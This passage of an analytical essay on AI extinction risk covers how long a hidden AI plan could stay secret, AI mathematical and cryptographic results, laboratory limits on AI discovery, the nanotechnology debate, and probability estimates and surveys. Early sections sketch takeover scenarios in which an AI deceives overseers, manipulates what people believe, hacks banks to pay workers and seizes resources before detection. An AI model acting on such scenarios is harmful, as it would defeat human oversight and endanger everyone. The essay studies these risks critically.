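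A long plan gives people many chances to notice it. If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody uncovers the plan, the chance that it stays secret for three years is about 16%. But a good deceiver could lower the monthly chance to, say, 0.5%, and the plan would then have about an 83% chance of staying secret for three years.

Large emissions into the atmosphere would be hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An attacker who made 300 million tonnes of a gas over ten years would emit more than that each year if only 0.1% of it leaked. However, scientists can overlook a gas they aren't measuring. In 2014 a team reported four ozone-destroying gases that nobody had known were in the air. Old air samples showed that they had been accumulating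 since the 1960s, and more than 74,000 tonnes had escaped.

Large physical projects can stay hidden for longer than their size suggests. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but the Soviet Union hid the programme's size from them for well over a decade, without the help of AI, until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

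The Existential Risk Observatory thinks an AI might not need to hide a weapon. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it suggests that an AI could manipulate what people read and believe until they no longer wanted to resist, and could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges to pay people for the work it needed done. People might see all of this happen and not recognise it as a threat. An expert in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks extinction could come quite quickly, through a rogue AI, or more gradually. In either case, a warning would have to come before the takeover to be useful, when nobody had yet died. Somani and colleagues similarly say that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

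RAND's finding is most reassuring about plans that need a lot of material or many separate attacks, and least reassuring about an AI that takes control first. It also can't be applied to every unknown technology, because one that spread by itself and did its damage late might give no warning.

Even a capable adversary might be preceded by warnings, because an AI that can deceive everybody will probably come after AIs that can deceive only some people, and those earlier systems should sometimes get caught. For a dangerous AI to take people by surprise, either the ability to hide would have to arrive suddenly or people would have to ignore earlier failures. The second is more plausible. Dinaburg may be right that the incidents of 2026 were ordinary security failures, but an early failure by a dangerous AI could look much the same. Somani and colleagues found that nobody has set clear thresholds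 for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

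## What AI can discover, and what still needs experiments

How much warning people get about a new danger depends partly on how fast AI can turn an idea into something physical. In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that experts had expected to stay open for decades, and it found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It has achieved much less in laboratories, because experiments take time and materials however good the idea is.

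### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, 2026. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. The pace surprised the company's mathematicians. On October 6, OpenAI published 372 results. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One proof settled a conjecture that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving for as long as he had known her. She said the proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

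The most famous result is a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20 after months of work with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones. Those zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

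Volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs checked the logic. Two of those programs have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof. Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, but the proof came surprisingly early. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and that forecasters had also thought an early one unlikely.

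The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments, so at a typical moment they are much more spread out. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which limits how small a space can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction. OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in all dimensions on October 18, and a computer had checked the proof a day later, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Human mathematicians had already proved local smoothing in two dimensions, and in 2025 Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved Kakeya in three. When Tao (2026) explained their proof to a general audience in August, in *Rotating needles in space*, Kakeya was still open in higher dimensions. The AI proof of local smoothing settled all of those cases eight weeks later.

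Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It grew out of equations that two physicists wrote down in 1954 (4gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Physicists had relied on the theory for half a century without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On October 26, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the pure version, without matter, is well defined. That is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, and the other half was still open in late November.

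Five outside experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, kept the Yang–Mills proof private while they examined it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* as a claim they had "neither expected nor solicited". They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work. The result puts a familiar theory on firm foundations, but it doesn't provide a new source of energy or a new material.

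In these cases experts had mostly expected the answer but not the date. In computer science, many had expected the wrong answer. The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard puzzle in which a computer must decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions. For a puzzle with n variables, the hypothesis holds that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had used it for years to argue that other problems were hard too. In October OpenAI's system found an algorithm whose exponent grows a little more slowly than n, roughly as

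n × log log n / √(log n)

In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow declared the hypothesis "toast", and two other researchers had already posted simpler proofs. Experts were wrong about what was possible, but the practical gain is small and almost nothing outside their field changed. If we use natural logarithms and ignore a constant that the formula leaves out, the number multiplying n falls only from 0.74 for a puzzle with a thousand variables to 0.63 for one with a trillion. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

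### Weaknesses in cryptography

The cryptographic discoveries could matter much more outside mathematics. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods, so outside mathematicians can't check the work as they checked the Riemann proof. After a briefing from the US, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

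Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so they developed replacements that rely on different mathematics. The new weaknesses don't affect those replacements. Preparing for the quantum threat therefore also gave people a defence against a danger they hadn't foreseen. The replacements protect only organisations that have switched to them, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now.

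The replacements may not be secure either. Earlier that week, Anthropic had announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical.

Computers run banks, hospitals and power grids, so someone who broke their encryption could harm people without laboratory work. These weaknesses are the best evidence from 2026 that AI can make an unforeseen advance with physical consequences. They are weak evidence that AI could cause extinction, because an attacker who could read every encrypted message would still need a way to kill people who don't depend on computers.

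### Why these fields suit AI

Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, appeared on the day Alpöge released his. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, but mathematicians were still working through the draft four days later. By contrast, volunteers had needed only about a day to check 17 million lines of Lean. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that Lean is a much stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

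An AI can try many ideas that fail if each check is fast and cheap. Suppose one idea in a thousand works. If a check takes a second and costs a cent, each success takes about 17 minutes and $10 on average. If a check takes a week and costs $1,000, and a laboratory can run only one at a time, each success takes about 19 years and $1 million. Developers can also train better models on the results of automatic checks, as they do with the results of Go games. According to OpenAI's summary of a March 2026 conversation, Tao and Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, discussed how AI can help solve mathematical problems, especially where verification is strong.

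People disagree about what AI's success in mathematics implies for other fields. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams considers that possibility but also suggests that the ability needed to prove it may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. The proof shows that AI can find very long chains of reasoning that people had missed for over 160 years, which makes it more plausible that AI could find dangerous combinations of known facts. But a proof contains only consequences of what mathematicians already accept, while a new weapon might depend on a fact about matter that nobody has measured.

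### What AI has done in laboratories

The best test of whether AI helps beginners with practical biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use AI models. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (about 7%) in the internet-only group.

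The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6, so AI might have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The models tested are well over a year old, and the trial didn't test what AI could do for experts. The trial is good evidence that models with excellent scores on written biology tests didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

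In an automated laboratory, robots carry out the experiments instead of a beginner. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory and used the results to choose what to try next. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, it had cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. The AI made real experimental progress, but it improved a known process, and people still had to prepare and load the materials.

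An earlier project shows why such results should be read with caution. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had made real substances, but the software had made mistakes in identifying them, and many were probably already known.

### What slows down laboratory work

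Some facts can be learned only through experiments, and this is the most basic obstacle to discovery by AI. AlphaFold, for example, learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had already determined. Each structure typically cost around $100,000 to determine, for a total of about $17 billion. In a field without such data, an AI would have to get somebody to produce it.

Materials can be a bigger obstacle than ideas. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Most of the money went to factories that produced uranium and plutonium. If an AI had supplied a perfect bomb design in 1942, it would have saved the physicists a lot of work, but the United States would still have needed the factories.

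Some processes also take a fixed amount of time. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and design a molecule to act on it, which took about 18 months. It then took more than four years to reach published results from a trial with 71 patients. If a share w of a project consists of waiting that AI can't shorten, and AI does everything else k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

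1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If waiting takes up 30% of a ten-year project and AI does the rest 10,000 times as fast, the project still takes about three years. If AI did the rest only ten times as fast, the project would take 3.7 years, so beyond a certain point faster thinking makes little difference.

Random measurement error means more tests are needed. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 substances, of which one has the property it wants, and 5% of the useless ones pass by chance. The laboratory ends up with about 50 false successes and one real one. Two more rounds of testing would probably remove all the false ones if the errors were independent, but each round takes time. If the instrument is faulty, repeating the test won't help.

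A good enough simulation would avoid many of these problems, but accurate simulation is often impossible in practice. To describe 300 interacting electrons exactly, even if each had only two possible states, a computer would generally have to track 2^300 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Chemists use approximations instead, but small errors in these can greatly change the result. At room temperature, an error of 3 kilocalories per mole in the energy needed to start a reaction changes its predicted speed about 160-fold. Weather, epidemics and human societies are also hard to simulate, because small errors in the starting state can grow until the forecast is useless, even if the equations are right.

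### How AI could get round the obstacles

Better theory reduces the number of experiments needed. The physicists at Los Alamos understood their uranium bomb well enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test. They tested the plutonium bomb before using it, because its design was much less certain. Both designs relied on years of measurements, so even for the uranium bomb, theory replaced only the final test.

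An AI with money could also run more experiments at once. Suppose it is looking for one useful substance among a billion candidates, and a week-long test can show whether a group contains it. By testing half of the remaining candidates each time, the AI could find the substance in 30 tests, or about seven months. If it could run 1,000 tests in parallel, it could divide the remaining candidates into 1,000 groups each week and finish in three weeks, but it would have to pay for 3,000 tests instead of 30. This approach doesn't work where a researcher must build one device before designing the next, or where the substances in a group interfere with each other.

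People who think AI could quickly create a new weapon are right that having no body is a weak barrier. Companies already carry out experiments for customers they never meet, and the Ginkgo project showed that a model can direct robots. But hired workers can become suspicious, suppliers can refuse orders, and today's robotic laboratories handle familiar procedures far better than equipment nobody has used before. An entirely new technology would also need new instruments, which somebody would have to build and test.

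The remaining delay therefore varies by technology. An attack on software needs almost no physical experiments, and a new use for an existing industrial chemical might need few. A machine unlike anything people have made could need thousands, many of them done one after another.

### The dispute over molecular machines

Molecular nanotechnology is an extreme example of such a machine, and people have argued about it for forty years. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could in principle build almost any stable object atom by atom, by pressing reactive molecules into place. One assembler would be too slow to be useful for making anything visible. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so an assembler placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to build one gram.

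Drexler's answer was to have assemblers build more assemblers. A machine of a billion atoms that worked at the same speed could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. If each copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion machines after ten hours. He warned that uncontrolled copies might consume living things across the planet, a danger known as "grey goo". In *Nanosystems* (1992) he supported the proposal with detailed calculations. He and Chris Phoenix later argued that such an accident was unlikely because nanotechnology factories wouldn't need free-living replicators, though someone might still build such machines on purpose.

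Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that there wouldn't be room for them at that scale. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He called the second problem "sticky fingers", meaning that the atoms would bond to the fingers and the machine couldn't let go of them.

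Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of that kind, and that living cells already build complex molecules without them. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water, and asked how anything like it could make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that his assemblers would work in a dry environment and wouldn't use biological machinery. By the time their published exchange ended in 2003, with Smalley accusing Drexler of frightening children, each man was largely criticising a machine that the other wasn't talking about.

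In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast molecular assemblers, machines that would build things by placing atoms or molecules precisely, would work, how often they would make errors or what they could build. It recommended experiments. Researchers had already moved single atoms with the tips of microscopes, which shows that precise placement is possible, but nobody has built an assembler.

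### Nanotechnology as a route to extinction

Assemblers are central to one of Yudkowsky's best-known scenarios, in *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AI designs molecules and pays people, who don't know what the molecules are for, to make and combine them. These form microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everybody at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, but the bound is informative only if the scenario has a reasonable chance of working.

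The computational physicist who writes online as titotal examined that chance in *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023), named after Yudkowsky's term for the machines. He found that most of the work on building with diamond consisted of calculations, and that the few experiments were far from producing a working machine. A British project set up to test some of the calculations had made little progress with diamond itself. He also argued that simulations of the reactions involved are too slow and inaccurate to replace experiments, so an AI would need a long programme of trial and error, which he doubted it could finish quickly or in secret.

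The lack of progress on assemblers is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because very few people have tried to build one. If thousands of well-funded scientists had worked on them for forty years and failed, it would be reasonable to think the idea was flawed. The handful of small projects so far would probably have failed even if the idea was sound. Their failure is still evidence against assemblers being close to existing technology, and an AI would need them to be close if it had to build one before anyone noticed.

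Defenders of the scenario can drop the idea of diamond machines and cite living cells as evidence that molecular machines can copy themselves. Scientists can also now design proteins that don't occur in nature. But cells need water, food and moderate temperatures, and they have predators and competitors. The machines in Yudkowsky's story are dangerous because they lack these weaknesses. Nobody has shown that one machine could have both the proven abilities of a cell and the strength of diamond.

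Drexler's calculations addressed whether a finished assembler could work. They couldn't show how to make the first one with existing tools, or how many attempts that would take. Someone judging a technology that doesn't exist yet needs to know both whether it could work and how to build it, and a strong case that it could work can make building it look easier than it is. Smalley, by contrast, found faults in one design and concluded that no design could work, which would require an argument that covers every possible design. Experts can be wrong about such general limits.

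Both sides could learn more from small experiments than from more essays. Suppose researchers built a device that placed atoms automatically, and then measured how often it made mistakes. At one mistake per million atoms, a machine of a billion atoms would contain about 1,000 faults. A 90% chance of building it with no faults would require an error rate of about one in ten billion. A measured rate close to that would make assemblers much more plausible. If the rate stayed at one in a thousand despite years of serious work, Yudkowsky's version of the danger would seem remote.

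## How unknown routes enter a probability estimate

Experiments showing that nobody could build an assembler would rule out only one route to extinction. Anyone estimating the total risk would still have to decide how much probability to leave for routes that nobody has described. Any estimate of the total already includes a number for those routes, even if it is zero, although some critics object to assigning one.

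### Splitting the risk into parts

An AI, or people using one, can deliberately cause extinction only if they want to, have the power to attempt it and find a route that works. Let a be the chance that an AI or its users both seek extinction and have the power to attempt it. Let L be the chance that a listed route would work for them, and u the chance that an unforeseen route would work if no listed one did. The risk of deliberate extinction is then

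a × (L + (1 − L) × u)

Suppose a is 5% and L is 20%. Without any unforeseen routes, the risk is 5% of 20%, or 1%. If unforeseen routes would succeed in half of the cases where listed ones fail, they add 40 percentage points to the chance of success, and the risk rises to 5% of 60%, or 3%. The table gives the risk for other values of a and L.

| Chance of a serious attempt (a) | Chance that a listed route works (L) | Chance that an unforeseen route works if those fail (u) | Risk from listed routes alone | Total risk |
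|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 50% | 0.002% | 0.006% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% | 4.75% | 4.875% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.005% | 2.5% |

If a is only 1 in 10,000, unforeseen routes still triple the risk, but the total can't exceed 1 in 10,000 however many exist. If the listed routes would work 95% of the time, unforeseen ones add little to the risk. They matter most when a serious attempt is fairly likely and the listed routes are unlikely to work, as in the last row, where they multiply the risk by 500.

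This helps show what people disagree about. Thorstad's criticism of the idea that AIs would seek power is a reason to lower a. Vermeer's team at RAND studied three of the routes that contribute to L. Yudkowsky and Soares think u is close to 100% for a superintelligence. Someone who accepts Thorstad's criticism can leave u vague, but someone who accepts only the RAND team's conclusions can't, because the total depends more on u when the listed routes look safer.

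The formula is easy to misuse because all its parts must refer to the same attacker. Suppose that 4 of the 5 percentage points in a come from people using fairly ordinary AI, and 1 from a superintelligence. If the ordinary attackers would succeed 10% of the time and the superintelligence 60% of the time, the total risk is 1%. Someone who counts both kinds of attacker in a, but imagines only a superintelligence when estimating u, would get 3%.

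People can also overestimate u by thinking only about whether a lethal technology is possible. The attacker has to find it, build it and use it before anyone intervenes. If there is an 80% chance that such a technology exists, a 50% chance that the attacker finds it in time and a 50% chance that they then build and use it, u is 20%. With a at 5% and L at 20%, the total is 1.8%.

### Routes that nobody intends

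An accident can cause extinction without anyone seeking it, so the calculation of accidental risk leaves out the chance that someone does. A rough estimate can instead multiply three other chances: that AI starts a process capable of killing everyone, that people fail to stop it in time, and that it then reaches the last survivors. If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, the accidental risk is 0.1%. Adding an independent 3% risk of deliberate extinction gives about 3.1%.

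The urn model gives a similar estimate for research accidents, based on the number of discoveries and the danger of each. When an obedient AI discovers a weapon and a person uses it and kills everyone, the case belongs in the first formula if the person sought extinction, and with the accidents if they only wanted to win a war.

An estimate needs separate values of u for deliberate attacks and for accidents. A skilled attacker looks for a plan that works and changes it when something goes wrong, but nobody does this in an accident. If only one in 10,000 possible chains of failures would kill everyone, a good enough planner might find it, but an accident would follow it only by chance.

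### Leaving room for "something else"

Forecasters who divide a risk among its causes can add a catch-all category, "something not on the list", and give it its own share of the probability. The philosopher John Leslie did something similar in 1996, when he warned of a danger that would surprise people as the Antarctic ozone hole had. Bostrom argued in 2002 that every list of existential risks needs a catch-all, because it would be foolish to be confident that people had already thought of all the important risks.

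The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 1 in 6 in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the risk from AI whose aims conflict with ours at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from unforeseen risks caused by humans at 1 in 30, and from other risks caused by humans at 1 in 50. All of these figures include existential catastrophes other than extinction.

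Ord sorted the risks by source, not by route, so the 1 in 30 isn't the chance of an unforeseen route. If a hostile AI killed everyone with a weapon nobody had imagined, the event would belong under AI. If a well-behaved AI discovered the weapon and a person used it, the event would probably belong under unforeseen risks. Ord's two figures are therefore consistent with almost any chance of a catastrophe through an unforeseen route involving AI, from zero, if no such route exists, to about 13%, if every catastrophe in both categories happens through one.

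In a report on 12 risks to civilisation published five years earlier, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's figure is 33 times as high. Neither estimate is based on data about unknown risks, and it isn't clear what data would show which is more accurate. Ord has said he would have given a higher figure if he hadn't expected people to become more careful as the dangers grew.

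Michael Dickens, who has written about unknown existential risks, thinks people may be assigning them too little probability. On Ord's list, natural dangers that have always existed look small, dangers from the 20th century look larger, and dangers that depend on future technology look largest. If that trend continues, the worst dangers may be ones nobody has discovered yet. Dickens finds the argument compelling but is no more than 50% confident that it is right.

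He also gives a good reason to doubt it. A danger may look large when it is new because nobody has studied it yet. People who had just heard of asteroid impacts might have thought them a likely way for humanity to end, but the long record of survival and decades of astronomy have shown the risk in any one century is tiny. If every new danger starts with an exaggerated estimate that falls as people learn more, the newest will always look worst, even if the real risks aren't growing.

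Dickens separates dangers that are already possible but unnoticed from dangers that require some future technology. Normally only the first kind should affect an estimate for the next ten years, but if AI compressed a century of science into a decade, both kinds should. He also considered whether a complete classification of dangers could show that nothing was missing, but gave up on making one after about a dozen categories, which included a worldwide loss of the desire to have children.

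### Counting species nobody has caught

There is a well-tested way to estimate the chance of meeting something new. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in breaking German codes. If N observations include n₁ types that have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is

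n₁ / N

For example, a naturalist catches 200 butterflies, and 12 of the species turn up only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 12 in 200, or 6%. This is because any of the 200 could equally have been caught last, and its species would have been new at that point only if it was the sole example, which is true of 12 of them.

This method can't work directly for extinction, because humanity has never gone extinct, so N is zero. A forecaster could instead apply it to dangers that people survived or avoided, such as atomic bombs, the burning of the atmosphere, Castle Bravo, ozone loss, nuclear winter and mirror bacteria. If these are six different types, each has appeared once, and the estimated chance that the next danger will be of a new type is 100%. If the four that involve nuclear weapons count as one type, only ozone loss and mirror bacteria have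 appeared once, and the estimate falls to 33%. If all six count as one type, "dangers from science", the estimate is zero.

Biologists have fairly settled rules for what counts as a species, but no such rules exist for types of danger. The method also assumes that the observations are a random sample from an unchanging population, whereas famous dangers are not a random sample and AI may change which discoveries people make. Even a reliable answer would give only the chance that the next danger is of a new type, not the chance that it would kill everyone.

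### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg looked at the same problem from another direction in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*. When scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that they have made a mistake may be much larger than the risk they calculated. Write X for the disaster and A for the statement that the argument is sound. The probability of the disaster is

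P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose scientists calculate a risk of 1 in a million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case, that possibility adds 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The mistake could be in the underlying theory, in the model built from it (as at Castle Bravo) or in the arithmetic.

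The RAND team didn't attach a probability to its conclusions. But suppose a similar study found that an attempt to cause extinction has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If there is a 10% chance that the study missed something important, and a 5% chance of success if it did, the overall chance of success is about 0.5%, or 500 times the study's figure. If the chance of an attempt is 5%, the risk of extinction is then about 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 2 million. The study's figure would account for most of the overall chance of success only if the chance of an important mistake were below about 1 in 5,000, which is a lot to expect of a small team working on an unfamiliar subject.

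The formula doesn't make every remote danger serious, because a flaw in a reassuring argument rarely means that the disaster will happen. If Bethe had made a mistake in 1942, the atmosphere might still have been safe. Some disasters would remain very unlikely even if the argument against them were faulty. The 5% in the example therefore needs its own justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify numbers of this sort.

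Anyone who uses both formulas also risks counting unforeseen routes twice. Missing a route is one of the mistakes a study of listed routes could make, so someone who has already included unforeseen routes in u should use the second formula only for other mistakes, such as underestimating a pathogen.

Very high estimates need the same correction. According to Axios, Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%. Suppose the arguments for that figure have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 20% if they are. The estimate then falls to about 92%. To keep it at 99.99%, he would have to be almost certain that his arguments were sound and that nothing unforeseen would prevent the catastrophe.

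### How the list itself changes the estimate

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system. People attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the same diagram with three branches removed. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but it attributed only 14%. The second group had overlooked most of the causes missing from the diagram, and professional mechanics made the same mistake.

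If people think about AI this way, they will give too little probability to routes missing from the list. But a detailed list can also make the total estimate too high. In their 1994 paper on support theory, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge an event's probability by how much supporting evidence its description brings to mind. Splitting the description into specific cases, which psychologists call unpacking, brings more evidence to mind and raises the estimate, even though the event is the same.

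Tversky and Koehler asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Splitting unnatural causes in the same way raised the total from 32% to 53%. The true figures were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural causes, so splitting made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes much less accurate.

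A single detailed story can have a similar effect. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and their typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. Their typical answer was 0.47%, although an invasion followed by a break in relations can't be more likely than a break in relations for any reason.

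A vivid account of robot factories or a pathogen may make those routes seem more likely than they are, and other routes less likely. These errors push the total in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A forecaster can partly check for them by estimating the total risk first and the listed routes later. If the total is 3% and the listed routes add up to 4%, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

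### What surveys and tournaments have found

Figures for p(doom) are hard to compare, because they mix extinction with other outcomes and many have no date.

For the newest survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 AI models, instead of people, for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The middle 90% of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers aren't independent evidence, because the models have probably learned from published estimates, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher figures, but nobody knows whether that reflects better judgement.

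In the autumn of 2026, individual researchers gave widely varying estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites about 50%, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. It also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hinton has also given a figure, but he told CNN that anyone who does so is making a wild guess.

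The date attached to an estimate can also change when other people repeat it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, but a few lines later describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. This error doesn't affect Shendruk's main complaint, that no data support the figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, experts attributed about two-thirds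 of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some said that AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

A study of 272 experts, also from June 2026, used a much lower threshold. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of risk were each more than 10% likely to cause one within five years. With practical safeguards, 5 of the 24 stayed above 10%, according to the University of Queensland (2026). These figures are almost no evidence about extinction, because a million deaths is only about one person in 8,000.

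For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers without asking for probabilities. One open question was what worried them most about AI, according to Responsible AI UK's article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The article says the survey suggests they are not concerned about extinction. An open question lets respondents name a danger that the survey's designers hadn't thought of, but a respondent whose main worry is misinformation may still think there is a 5% chance of extinction.

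The question Kauk put to AI models comes from an autumn 2023 survey of researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey used several versions of the question. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. For the version Kauk used, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and a few very high answers raised the average to 16.2%, more than three times the median.

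In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the survey's questions promote the view that AI is an existential threat. Another worry is that only people who already feared extinction would answer, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that almost everyone who took the survey answered the questions about extinction. Who takes part can still make a large difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend an event at Harvard gave far higher answers before it began than the survey's respondents had, though the question was worded slightly differently.

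The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June through October 2022, according to the institute's announcement of the results. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, which is slightly broader than the death of everyone. The table compares the tournament's results with other surveys' estimates of the probability of extinction, disempowerment or mass death.

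| Source and date | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kauk, November 2026 | AI models | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
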